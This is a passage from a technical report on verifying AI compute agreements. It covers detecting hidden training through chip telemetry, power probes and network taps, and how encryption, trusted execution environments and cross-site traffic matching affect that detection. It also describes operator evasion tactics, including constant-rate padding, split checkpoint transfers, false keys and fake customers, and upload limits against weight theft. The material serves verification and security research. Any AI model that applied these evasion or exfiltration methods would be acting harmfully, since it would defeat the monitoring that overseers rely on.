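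Rahman and Tajdari list what would have to change before a verifier could rely on chip counters. The monitor must read the counters by a route the operator can't alter. The chip must sign the readings with a key held in hardware and tie each to a fresh random number, so that the operator can't reuse old readings. A check at startup must also show that nobody has replaced the monitoring software, for instance with a version that labels everything as inference. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, start from the premise that current chips offer little telemetry this reliable. They explore timing and memory measurements that could indicate how heavily a chip is in use even when neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy.

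Another solution is to take measurements from outside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and 25 kinds of non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on AI models that were not in its training data. When training was disguised in four unfamiliar ways, the classifier detected at least 99 percent of it for three disguises and between 48 and 88 percent for the fourth. An additional rule raised detection for the fourth to at least 98 percent. This method requires physical access to the machines, and probably a continuous presence on site.

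A verifier can also use outside measurements to check the operator's counters. Rahman and Tajdari put a household smart plug on one desktop computer and compared its readings with the power the chip reported. For ordinary workloads, the two rose and fell almost one for one. Some disguised workloads drew more than 100 extra watts elsewhere in the computer, which the plug measured but the chip's counters could not. A tap could provide a similar check on network data. The operator's counters would cover every link at almost no cost, and the verifier would compare them with a tap on a few randomly chosen links.

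### Three percent of 10,000 nodes

Even honest data produces false alarms. Suppose that an agreement covers 10,000 nodes, all of them compliant, and that the classifier mistakes 3 percent of other work for training, about the rate in Rahman and Tajdari's test. One look at every node gives

10,000 × 0.03 = 300 false alarms

That rate appears to apply to each 30-second window, in which case a full day of monitoring would produce 864,000.

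If there are also 256 nodes secretly training, as many as DeepSeek used for V3, and the classifier detects 98.9 percent of them, it raises 253 real alarms in addition to the 300 false ones, so 46 percent of all alarms are real. If it detects only 43 percent, as with the hardest disguise, it raises 110 real alarms, or 27 percent of the total. In the study, about 97 percent of alarms were correct, but well over half of the runs were training. The share of correct alarms is much lower at a site where nearly everyone complies.

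Repeated observation makes detection much more accurate if the errors are independent. For example, a verifier could flag a node only when at least 6 of the 20 windows in a ten-minute period look like training. With a 3 percent chance of error in each window, a compliant node would be flagged about once in 50,000 cases, so the expected number of false flags among 10,000 compliant nodes is 0.2. A training node with a 43 percent chance of detection per window would still be flagged 92 percent of the time.

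Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a service that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next.

| Source of the 3% error rate | Compliant nodes flagged, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Chance, in every window anew | 0.2 |
| One third from workloads that always look like training, the rest chance | About 100 |
| Entirely from workloads that always look like training | 300, however long the verifier watches |

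Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations. If the errors in any two windows have a correlation of ρ, then n windows carry about as much information on the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 20 windows are worth 1.9, and no number of windows is ever worth more than two. The published errors suggest that this correlation is substantial. In the study by Whalen and colleagues they were concentrated among similar programs, and in Rahman and Tajdari's the detection rate ranged from 43 to 100 percent depending on the disguise.

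Correlation between nodes matters too. If 10,000 compliant nodes erred independently, the number of false alarms would usually stay within about 35 of 300, and an extra 253 alarms would be noticeable even if nobody could tell which ones they were. But thousands of nodes may run the same service, and one software update could make all of them trigger false alarms overnight, or stop triggering them.

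However, the verifier can investigate a persistent error once instead of each time it recurs. If 300 flagged nodes turn out to run two unusual services, inspectors can examine both and add them to the classifier's training data as labeled examples. The alarms should then stop until the software changes. The verifier can also raise the classifier's threshold without retraining it, but the classifier will then miss more AI training.

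A monitor can instead learn only what the declared work looks like and flag any departure from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) did this with the electric current of a chip. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate from. Gaps in the recordings of declared work can also undermine the method.

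In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) set the false-alarm rate for a whole day rather than a single window. They simulated a power meter for an entire facility, allowed one false alarm per thousand runs, and still caught at least 87 percent of training under the most effective disguise they found. The simulated training steps lasted about a second, so covering steps as long as DeepSeek's would require extending the search to much slower cycles.

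Using a power meter and a network tap together should produce fewer false alarms than using either alone, but multiplying their error rates would exaggerate the benefit. Kimpson and colleagues explain that the meter detects a regular cycle of work, which is not unique to training. A simulation that computes and exchanges data in step could therefore set off both.

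## What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Encryption alone would not stop classifiers that work from byte counts and flow records, because they don't read the contents of the traffic. But a verifier needs the contents to determine which computation took place. Encryption hides more or less depending on where in the network the operator applies it.

Application encryption, usually TLS, protects the data that two programs exchange, such as a browser and a web server. Network encryption, such as IPsec or Google's PSP, protects whole packets on their way from one machine to another. Link encryption, called MACsec on Ethernet, protects a single cable. The device at each end encrypts everything it sends, so every switch along the way decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next cable. Some chips can also encrypt NVLink and PCIe links.

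| Encryption | Endpoints a tap can still identify | Sizes | Timing and direction | Total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Both machines, and the port numbers of the programs | Each message, plus a small constant | Visible | Visible for each connection |
| IPsec or PSP | Both machines, or only two gateways if the traffic runs through a tunnel | Each packet | Visible | Visible for each pair of machines or gateways |
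| MACsec | In a routed network, only the devices at the two ends of the cable | Each packet | Visible | Visible for the whole cable |
| NVLink or PCIe encryption | The chips or switches at the two ends of the link | Each transfer, if the verifier knows the vendor's format | Visible | Visible for the whole link |

The volume of an all-reduce stays visible because encrypted data takes up about as much space as the original. Two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation for TLS:

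size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant for each message. In DeepSeek's training run, each chip sent about 1.3 GB of gradients per step. If the network splits this into packets of 4,096 bytes and encryption adds 40 bytes to each, the total grows by

1.3 GB × 40/4,096 ≈ 13 MB

or 1 percent. The other copies still need all the corrections, and the burst still comes every 19.9 seconds.

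Some equipment is an exception because it encrypts the entire signal on a fiber, including the idle periods, so a tap records only a constant stream. *Data protection in Amazon EC2*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes encryption at this physical layer for traffic between AWS facilities. A tap on an external link should therefore sit on the data-center side of any such equipment.

The encryption layers differ mainly in whether they leave the endpoints visible. With TLS or network encryption between machines, the verifier can still work out which chips exchange data, and so separate the expert traffic within a model copy from the gradients sent between copies. With MACsec, the two kinds of traffic merge on any cable they share. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, gradients may make up only about one percent of the combined traffic.

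Encryption is a bigger problem for taps that record traffic. A captured fragment of encrypted gradients looks as random as any other encrypted data. Good encryption also turns the same data into different ciphertext each time, so the operator cannot reproduce a hash of the ciphertext from the original data alone.

### Which AI systems encrypt their internal links

AWS encrypts its scale-out network by default. Large AI jobs there communicate through a network adapter called EFA. It is the only hardware on AWS that lets servers write directly into each other's memory, according to Nvidia's *EFA (RDMA over AWS Fabric) on EKS*. AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2* states that EFA works with NCCL, the Nvidia software that carries out all-reduces. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the servers' hardware automatically encrypts EFA traffic, including traffic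 to a shared file system, without slowing it down. This encryption covers most of AWS's Nvidia servers for large AI jobs and its servers with first- and second-generation Trainium chips, which Amazon designs. Servers with Trainium3 chips also use EFA but are not on AWS's list of servers that encrypt it.

Google's *Encryption in transit*, last updated in April 2025, describes automatic encryption between virtual machines that communicate over private addresses, and the use of PSP within and between data centers. It treats NVLink and the links inside TPU pods as separate networks that this encryption does not cover. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022) explain that Google moved encryption to network cards because doing it in software had taken about 0.7 percent of its processing power.

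On Nvidia chips, encryption is part of confidential computing, an optional mode that protects a customer's work from the owner of the machine. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), on servers with eight Hopper chips, the generation of the H100, the mode encrypts traffic between the chips and the main processor but leaves NVLink unencrypted to improve performance. Blackwell chips have encryption hardware for NVLink, and the mode can protect up to eight of them together. The software took longer to arrive, and Nvidia's August 2025 release notes offered the mode only for single Blackwell chips (Nvidia, 2025). Later, a user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirmed that it worked on eight. Nvidia calls the Vera Rubin NVL72 the first system to offer confidential computing for a whole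 rack.

Turning the mode on now reduces speed only slightly. In Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, it lowered the inference throughput of a Blackwell Ultra server by 1 to 7.5 percent. The average over the 14 settings is about 4 percent, so the advertised "98% of performance" describes the better cases. The benchmark did not include training, and Cankaya judged in April 2026 that the technology was not yet mature enough for production training.

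| System | Scale-up links | Scale-out network | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Trainium unencrypted, according to Cankaya; NVLink depends on Nvidia's mode | Encrypted by default on listed servers | None |
| Google Cloud | Outside Google's default encryption | Encrypted by default between virtual machines on private addresses | 0.7% of processing power in the past, before network cards took over |
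| Nvidia Hopper, eight chips | Unencrypted even in the protected mode | Depends on the operator | No figure |
| Nvidia Blackwell, eight chips | Optional | Depends on the operator | 1–7.5% of inference throughput |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Available for the whole rack | Depends on the operator | Small, according to Nvidia |
| AMD, Cerebras and Groq | Unencrypted, according to Cankaya | Depends on the operator | No figure |

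Cankaya also wrote that most frontier AI computing runs on unencrypted internal networks. This was probably true of scale-up links, but it is too broad for scale-out networks. AWS encrypts most of its scale-out network, and Google probably does too, although Google's description does not specifically mention the high-speed networks between GPU servers. Both companies are among the largest owners of AI chips. There seems to be no published count of how much frontier computing runs on each kind of network, so nobody can confirm that most of it is unencrypted.

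The two clouds encrypt the fibers that are easiest for a verifier to tap. The links most likely to be unencrypted, which are copper links and those inside TPU pods, are also the hardest to tap. Even unencrypted NVLink traffic may be hard to interpret because its format is proprietary. A reply in the Nvidia forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* suggests that equipment for decoding it would be difficult to obtain.

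### What Microsoft's study of encrypted chats showed

McDonald and Bar Or tested how much the sizes and timing of encrypted messages reveal. They sent questions to 28 commercial language models and recorded the encrypted answers as they arrived. Some questions were rephrasings of one question about a sensitive topic, and more than 11,000 were about other things. They then checked whether classifiers could identify the sensitive topic from message sizes and the gaps between messages, including for phrasings that were not in the training data.

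For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers separated the topic from the rest almost perfectly, and in most cases packet sizes alone were enough. Adding random padding, sending several tokens together and inserting extra packets each made the attack less effective, but none of these defenses stopped it.

Only part of this result applies to the links between AI chips. The attack works because a streamed answer consists of many small messages of different sizes. A 1.3 GB gradient transfer fills hundreds of thousands of packets, nearly all the same size, so only the size and timing of the whole burst are informative. That signal is much easier to detect than a difference of a few bytes. However, an operator under an agreement controls both ends of every internal link and may shape the traffic to mislead the verifier, whereas the chat services had no reason to make one topic look like another.

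The study applies more directly to the external links, where it shows that the taps themselves pose a privacy risk. Cankaya's taps would send the verifier timestamps and packet headers along with the hashes. If a service streams its answers, such a log could reveal what some users were asking about, even without decryption. Reporting only the total traffic for each minute would lower the risk but give the verifier less information.

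### Hiding the pattern with constant traffic

An operator can remove the pattern completely by sending data at a constant rate and filling the gaps with meaningless bytes, which look the same as real data once encrypted. The table shows what it would take to hide DeepSeek's gradient traffic of 1.3 GB per step this way on one 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) link.

| Constant rate | Share of the link's capacity | Time for one gradient exchange | Share of traffic that is padding | Data sent per day |
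|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 MB/s | 0.13% | 20 seconds | None | 5.7 TB |
| 660 MB/s | 1.3% | 2 seconds | 90% | 57 TB |
| 5 GB/s | 10% | 0.26 seconds | 98.7% | 432 TB |
| 50 GB/s | 100% | 0.026 seconds | 99.9% | 4,320 TB |

At the lowest rate, each exchange would take as long as a whole training step, so the chips would spend much of their time waiting. At 5 GB/s, they would lose about a quarter of a second in every 20 seconds, and 90 percent of the link would remain free. This disguise would therefore take up little training time or useful capacity at a site where the links between model copies would otherwise be almost idle. If expert traffic crossed the same link, the constant rate would have to be higher, probably above 8 GB/s for DeepSeek-V3. Padding in both directions would also remove a clue that helps distinguish gradients from KV caches, which travel mainly one way.

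Padding cannot hide the total volume of traffic, however, which limits how much training could be taking place. Packaged answers need about 0.4 MB/s per chip. At that rate, one 1.3 GB exchange would take 54 minutes, so a constant stream no larger than the service needs could not hide ordinary training. A larger stream, such as a constant 5 GB/s, would have no obvious purpose between copies that supposedly only answer users.

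An inference-only agreement could reasonably treat such traffic as a breach in itself. It could require the operator to explain any sustained flow between copies above a set level, and count failure to explain it as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a deeper violation, and they suggest that an AI agreement could also make refusal a procedural violation.

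Honest operators have a reason to use padding, since it helps protect users from the attack in the Microsoft study. They need it only on the links to users, where it adds little traffic. Padding every 250-byte message to 1,000 bytes would raise the traffic to 1.5 MB/s per chip, still 44 times less than DeepSeek's gradients. The agreement could allow padding on those links and prohibit it between copies of the model.

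A rule that permits declared training is harder to enforce. The operator could declare a small training run and send enough constant traffic to hide a much larger one. The verifier could ban such padding here too, but would have to read the contents of the traffic to confirm that the operator had complied.

### Ways to read the contents

The simplest solution is to leave the tapped links unencrypted and secure the area around them. Traffic to users would still be encrypted outside the building. TLS connections typically end at a gateway that the operator controls, so a tap behind the gateway could record requests in readable form. Cankaya would also put the machines that check the recordings inside the secured area. On Nvidia hardware, the operator could leave the confidential mode off. On AWS, where encryption is automatic, Amazon would probably have to change its system.

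An operator who wants to keep the encryption could instead save the temporary session keys for each connection and produce them when the verifier asks about a recording. The keys take up little space. If each of 256 chips had connections to 1,000 others and changed its 32-byte keys every hour, a day's keys would fill about 200 MB. The sampled traffic could fill up to 221 TB.

The operator would have to save the keys from the start. Google's servers, for example, negotiate keys with forward secrecy, so a server's long-term key cannot decrypt old sessions. The operator may also have to log each message's position. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a scheme in which the encryption changes with every message and the receiver keeps its own count, so a sample that begins mid-stream might be unreadable even with the right key.

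A dishonest operator might give the verifier a false key. In AES-GCM, which both Google and Nvidia use, each message carries a tag computed with the key, and a wrong key normally fails the check. But an operator can prepare a message that passes under two different keys. To prevent this, the operator could give the verifier a hash of each key when the connection opens.

A third option is an active tap that intercepts the connection. It poses as the other endpoint to each side, decrypts the data, and encrypts it again before sending it on. The verifier then does not need the operator to save keys, but the parties have to trust a device that can read and change everything. Cankaya expects interception to be more complex and to slow the traffic somewhat, and does not settle whether anyone could build the TLS part in hardware simple enough to verify formally.

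| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted links in a secured area | Simple, and works with passive taps | Anyone who reaches the link can read the data |
| Saved session keys | Traffic stays encrypted until a challenge | Fails if the operator cannot obtain the keys; a theft would expose old recordings |
| Active interception | Needs no saved keys | Adds delay, and both endpoints have to accept the device |

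### Trusted execution environments

Nvidia's confidential mode creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose data and keys even the machine's operator cannot read. When a protected virtual machine starts, software inside it agrees on a session key with the chip without either side sending the key itself. The chip must then prove its identity and the state of its software, a step called attestation, before programs can run. The host computer cannot access the keys, and the system destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the chip resets. Even an operator who wanted to help the verifier decrypt a recording could not provide the keys.

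Cankaya writes that only trusted execution environments (TEEs) hide session keys from the operator by design, but other hardware can also keep keys from the operator. AWS encrypts certain drives inside its servers with keys that its staff cannot obtain, and the hardware destroys the keys when the customer stops the machine. Inspectors who arrived later would not be able to tell whether such a drive had held training data.

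Cankaya suggests active interception as a possible way around TEEs, but attestation is meant to prevent it. Nvidia's stated goals include protection against devices inserted into a PCIe connection to read data. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which machines check each other's credentials before they open a connection. An intercepting tap would need valid credentials, so the vendor would have to approve it. Nvidia's mode also turns off performance counters and restricts remote management to basic health data, which would leave the verifier with less telemetry.

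If the operator also controls the software inside the TEE, that software could save readable data before encrypting it. But without the keys, the verifier could not check that the saved data matched the recorded traffic. The monitoring software could also run inside the TEE. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems. The verifier would also have to trust the chipmaker's attestation.

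The privacy argument for TEEs is strong. Google built Private AI Compute to handle data such as screen contents and end-to-end encrypted messages. It designed the system so that its own staff cannot read this data, even in an emergency, and the data disappears when the session ends. If the operator had to keep readable recordings, or encrypted recordings and their keys, it would create the kind of archive Google set out to avoid, and a foreign government would help check it.

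Cankaya replies that most privacy-focused AI services already rely on rules such as keeping no logs and erasing data immediately. Taps on the external links would also guard against the threat that TEEs address, a dishonest operator who sends customers' data elsewhere. But while a tap might reveal that data had left the building, it would not stop employees inside from reading it, and customers usually cannot check whether a company follows its own rules.

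An agreement could reduce the conflict by allowing TEEs only in small groups of chips that serve users and have no high-capacity links to other groups. Prefill and decode machines would have to be in the same group, because the KV caches sent between them contain information about what users wrote. The operator would then have to make traffic readable only on links that could carry gradients between groups.

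## Watching the links that leave the facility

A training run needs data and produces a model that somebody wants to use, so the verifier watches a data center's external links for a training dataset coming in, a checkpoint going out, or a continuous exchange with another site training the same model. These links don't carry the gradients that the chips exchange inside the building.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, about the length of an average token of English text, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens comes to

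15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 TB

A 100 Gb/s link carries 12.5 GB/s, so it would deliver 60 TB in 80 minutes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bytes each, take up 2 TB, which the same link would send out in 160 seconds.

### Half a day of prompts, half a minute of answers

Whether such a transfer stands out depends on the normal traffic. In Cankaya's example, a unit of 256 chips sends out 96 MB/s of answers but takes in far less. Six of its servers process prompts, at 73,700 tokens a second each:

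6 × 73,700 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.8 MB/s

A site with 200,000 chips has about 781 such units, which together send about 75 GB/s and receive about 1.4 GB/s. They send more than they receive mainly because each token of an answer has its own packaging, while a prompt arrives in one piece.

The table compares the transfers with this traffic. Its last row is for a checkpoint that also holds the data needed to resume training, commonly a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages. With that data, the checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight.

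| Transfer | Size | Time at 100 Gb/s | Equivalent in normal traffic | Added traffic if spread over one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, inbound | 60 TB | 80 minutes | 12 hours | 50% |
| Weights only, outbound | 2 TB | 160 seconds | 27 seconds | 0.03% |
| Full checkpoint, outbound | 14 TB | 19 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.2% |

Relative to normal traffic, the dataset is about 1,600 times as large as the weights. A verifier who watched only total traffic would probably notice a dataset that arrived within a day, but would miss the weights, because they would add less traffic than the normal difference between a busy hour and a quiet one.

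An operator could also hide the transfer of the dataset by spreading it over the training run, because training does not need all the data at once. DeepSeek's run used 273 billion tokens a day, or about 13 MB/s at 4 bytes per token. That is less than 1 percent of the site's normal inbound traffic, and compressing the text would reduce it further.

Flow records would help the verifier more than traffic totals, because they show where the data goes. A 500-token answer is about 125 KB with its packaging, so 2 TB sent to a single address would be as much data as 16 million answers. To hide such a transfer, the operator would have to split the file among many addresses that look like customers.

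The figures for normal traffic are uncertain. Cankaya describes them as a minimum and had no measurements of the traffic entering and leaving a real AI data center. If the true traffic were 100 times higher, the margin Cankaya allows in estimating the cost of taps, the dataset would equal seven minutes of inbound traffic and the weights a quarter of a second of outbound traffic. The verifier would therefore have to measure each site for a while before judging what is unusual there, and a dishonest operator could inflate the traffic during that period.

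### Images, video and uploaded files

Text is the most compact thing an AI service sends. Cankaya ran a fast, lightweight image generator on H100 chips and found that it produced about 300 times as much data per chip-hour as a language model. If that comparison is with bare text, at 2 to 4 bytes per token, a site that made only images would send 180 to 360 GB/s. The weights would then equal 6 to 11 seconds of normal outbound traffic instead of 27, so a checkpoint, already hard to notice, would be slightly harder to notice. Video may add less, as it did in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-node experiment.

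Files that users upload matter more, because the inbound links otherwise carry so little traffic. Cankaya assumes 10,000 requests a second for a site with 100,000 chips, which suggests 20,000 for one with 200,000. The shares and file sizes in this table are only illustrations.

| What users send | Inbound traffic | A 60 TB dataset equals |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.4 GB/s | 12 hours |
| Text, and a 2 MB photo with every tenth request | 5.4 GB/s | 3 hours |
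| Text, and a 100 MB video with every hundredth request | 21.4 GB/s | 47 minutes |

The dataset is easier to notice than the weights, even at the site that receives video, but it no longer stands out there if it arrives over several days. AI agents that search the web also make the dataset harder to notice by adding incoming traffic, since a web page with its images and code is often much larger than the text the model reads from it.

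The verifier could recover some of the contrast by counting text and files separately. This may be easier at the building's edge than inside it because, according to Cankaya, the provider's servers elsewhere have usually decrypted users' traffic before it arrives.

### Innocent transfers and routes around the tap

Large transfers have many legitimate causes. Links between data centers carried heavy traffic long before anyone used them for training. *AI is Ready. Network is Not!* (Ashrafi, Sugiyama and Fukumitsu, 2026), a presentation by the Fujitsu company 1Finity, lists disaster recovery, copying stored data and moving work between sites as the traditional uses.

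| What the tap records | Possible innocent cause | What could separate it from a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 TB coming in | Customers' files, web pages for agents, a restored backup | Many unrelated senders, against one source |
| 2 TB coming in | Installation of a new model | A hash that matches a declared model |
| 2 TB going out | A backup, or the release of a model to other sites | Whether the site had a declared model to send |
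| Heavy traffic in both directions with one other site | Copies of stored data, KV caches, work moving between sites | Caches and copies run mainly one way; gradients go both ways at every step |

How plausible these explanations are depends on the rule in force. A site allowed to train declared models will regularly send out checkpoints, and the verifier has to compare each one with the declarations. An inference-only site should not need to send out any models, because the operator already has the originals elsewhere. An agreement could require advance notice of any outbound transfer above, say, 100 GB to a single recipient, which would exempt ordinary model responses. An operator who split a checkpoint into small pieces to avoid giving notice would be breaking the agreement in a second way.

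*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that model weights can leave a data center only through the internet connection or physically, for instance on a hard drive. External taps can monitor only the internet connection. A 2 TB drive fits in a pocket, and a few large drives can hold 60 TB, so weights could still leave undetected if searches at the entrance miss a drive.

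The training data may also already be inside the facility. Lockwood's notes on Microsoft's Fairwater data centers describe a separate building next to the AI chips with "exabytes of storage" and millions of processor cores that prepare data for training. One exabyte is a million terabytes, so a 60 TB dataset would take up 0.006 percent of it. If the verifier draws the boundary around the whole campus, the operator might never have to bring in a dataset. If the boundary encloses only the building with the chips, the dataset has to cross it, but so does all the legitimate storage traffic, so the verifier needs a storage tap, which costs more.

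For these reasons, the lack of a large inbound transfer is only weak evidence that a site is not training, but if one does occur, it is a good reason to ask the operator for an explanation.

### One training run at several sites

A developer may want to train on more chips than one site can power, and a cheat might spread a run over several sites to keep each one small. Either way, the sites have to exchange gradients. The simplest arrangement keeps each copy of the model within one site. The copies there first add up their gradients over the local network, so that only the sum has to travel. For a model with a trillion parameters, the sum is 2 TB. If two sites exchange it every 10 seconds, each needs

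2 TB / 10 s = 200 GB/s = 1.6 Tb/s

in each direction. In a ring of many sites, the all-reduce formula raises this to nearly 3.2 Tb/s per site. These are averages. If the sites had to finish the exchange within one second so that the chips did not wait long, two sites would need 16 Tb/s.

At a 200,000-chip site that also served users normally, this exchange would raise outbound traffic from 75 to 275 GB/s. Inbound traffic would rise from 1.4 to about 201 GB/s, more than 140 times the normal level for text. Continuous training across sites is therefore much easier to notice than the transfer of a dataset or checkpoint, unless the developer uses a training method that sends less data between sites.

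The equipment, however, is inconspicuous. Broadcom's *Thor Ultra*, a network card for AI servers, already handles 800 Gb/s, and *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026) forecasts 1.6 to 3.2 Tb/s for future cards. The 1Finity presentation includes a long-distance transceiver that carries up to 800 Gb/s. Two of these at each end would cover the average rate of 1.6 Tb/s, so inspectors can't assume that cross-site training requires a large installation.

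Distance alone adds little delay to training across sites. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that two of Microsoft's sites are roughly 700 miles apart. Light in a fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a signal between them needs at least 5.6 milliseconds one way and 11 for the round trip, which hardly matters in a training step of 10 seconds.

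But the sender has to keep transmitting while it waits for confirmation that earlier data has arrived. At 200 GB/s and 11 milliseconds, about 2.2 GB is in transit or unconfirmed at any moment. Ashrafi and colleagues report that conventional cards lose throughput as distance and speed increase, but that 1Finity's own card kept its throughput in their laboratory tests over up to 200 km. The company has an interest in this result, but the problem is real enough that several vendors are developing equipment for it under the name "scale-across".

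Microsoft has described its network in the most detail. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) announced a Fairwater site in Atlanta and a dedicated optical network connecting it to the first Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, and to older AI supercomputers. Microsoft says large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. It added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in one year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, manager Alistair Speirs says that "a network of sites" supports one training job.

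The announcement does not include the capacity of the links between the sites. Within each site, hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips can share a single network, with connections of 800 Gb/s between chips. The 1.6 Tb/s in the example above equals the combined network bandwidth of two chips, so a backbone built for this purpose could probably carry it easily.

Google has also trained Gemini models across several data centers, and in August 2025 Nvidia announced Spectrum-XGS, Ethernet equipment for connecting distant sites.

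Such networks make a verifier's job harder because heavy traffic between sites becomes normal. Microsoft uses its backbone to move work to wherever chips are free, including initial training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. Inference can also fill the links. The 512-chip prefill cluster described earlier would send 475 GB/s of KV caches, more than twice the gradient traffic in this example, although mostly in one direction.

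### Matching traffic between sites

If both ends of a link are declared, the verifier can compare what leaves one site with what enters the other. The simplest check is to count bytes. Suppose site A sends 275 GB/s, of which 75 GB/s goes to users and 200 GB/s supposedly goes to site B. If the tap at B records only 120 GB/s from A, the other 80 GB/s is going somewhere else, possibly to an undeclared site.

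The verifier can also compare timing. It counts the bytes that leave A and those that enter B in each short interval, then shifts one series against the other to find the delay at which they match best. For sites 700 miles apart, that delay should be about 6 milliseconds, or slightly more because fiber rarely runs in a straight line. Readings once a second would be enough to match bursts that return every 10 seconds, but measuring the delay takes precise clocks at both taps. Even the ordinary network card that Shah describes should be precise enough, since it keeps time to within nanoseconds.

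The third comparison, of hashes, can work even on encrypted traffic. If a machine at A encrypts a packet and a machine at B decrypts it, the encrypted contents cross both boundaries unchanged, so both taps compute the same hash as long as they exclude the headers that routers rewrite. With link encryption, the encrypted contents change from one cable to the next, so the hashes no longer match and the verifier has to rely on sizes and timing. A constant stream of padding would also hide the bursts, but the number of bytes leaving one site would still have to match the number arriving at the other.

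| Comparison | What it needs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Total bytes | Byte counters at both sites | Missing data that is small next to normal traffic |
| Timing | Synchronized clocks and short intervals | Constant-rate padding, or deliberate delays on the way |
| Hashes | Taps that hash the same part of each packet | New encryption or repackaging between the sites |

Traffic to users has no tap at the other end, so an operator could disguise another site as a group of customers. This would hide a checkpoint transfer better than continuous training, because it would be hard to explain why customers were together sending 200 GB/s to an AI service and receiving the same amount back, in bursts every 10 seconds.

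An operator could also route the data through a third location. Ashrafi and colleagues want the industry to replace fixed links between pairs of sites with shared hubs, where software connects any site to any other as needed. If data from several companies passed through such a hub, the verifier would need another tap there, or the hub's records, to work out which sites were communicating with each other. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of matching on traffic between AI data centers.

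Matching gives a verifier some chance of finding hidden data centers, which taps cannot otherwise do. But it can reveal a hidden site only if that site works with a declared one, because a site that trained alone would leave no trace at declared sites.

### Outbound limits that protect model weights

AI companies already have a reason to watch their outbound traffic, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed taking advantage of the weights' large size. He suggested limiting the total data that may leave the servers, ideally to less than the size of the model. With a limit that low, even a thief who controlled every machine inside could not send the weights out.

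This works only if legitimate answers take up very little space, so the proposal includes a way to compress them. The strong model runs in an inner data center, and an outer one communicates with users. Both hold the same weaker model, whose theft would do little harm. The weaker model predicts each token, and the inner site sends just enough information to correct the predictions. A token to which the weaker model gave probability p costs about

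−log₂(p) bits

so one that it considered 93 percent likely costs only 0.1 bits. Greenblatt thought that an average of 0.1 bits per token might be possible in an optimistic case. The table applies this to Cankaya's site of 200,000 chips, which generates about 300 million tokens a second.

| Form in which answers leave | Outbound traffic | Time until it adds up to 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 250 bytes per token | 75 GB/s | 27 seconds |
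| 2 bytes per token | 0.6 GB/s | 55 minutes |
| 0.1 bits per token | 3.8 MB/s | 6 days |

The middle row is probably the most useful to a treaty verifier, because adding the packaging outside the tap makes a checkpoint more than 100 times larger relative to normal traffic and doesn't require a second model.

The strictest version of the proposal looks less realistic now. Greenblatt expected a company's best model to generate at most about 100 times as many tokens as it had seen in training. Cankaya's site, running at full capacity for a year, would generate about 630 times as many tokens as a 15-trillion-token dataset contains. Even at 0.1 bits each, those tokens would total about 119 TB, enough for 60 copies of the weights. Greenblatt named the ratio of generated tokens to training tokens as the main uncertainty, and gave a 25 percent chance that the scheme could cheaply prevent theft that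 doesn't involve a physical break-in and a 60 percent chance that compression and upload limits would at least be a useful line of defense.

A limit can still slow a thief down, because the thief couldn't use all the traffic without real users noticing that their answers had been replaced by pieces of a stolen file. A thief who could use only 1 percent of the compressed traffic would need about 20 months. Redwood Research also suggests regularly rearranging the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together.

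Neither defense helps much against the data center's operator. The operator can invent customers who accept any answer, and so can use all of the traffic. This brings the time back to six days. The operator also knows how the weights have been rearranged.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a simpler form of the idea. Its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. When unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic eventually wants limits low enough that a thief would very likely be caught before getting the weights out.

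Anthropic lists these limits first among ten notable controls in its February 2026 Risk Report. They were still on the list in August, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but the company had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which, so outsiders cannot tell how completely the limits are in force. Anthropic also states in the February report that the controls are not meant to stop attacks by states or by insiders with lasting access to the weights, and a party suspected of violating a treaty may be both a state and such an insider.

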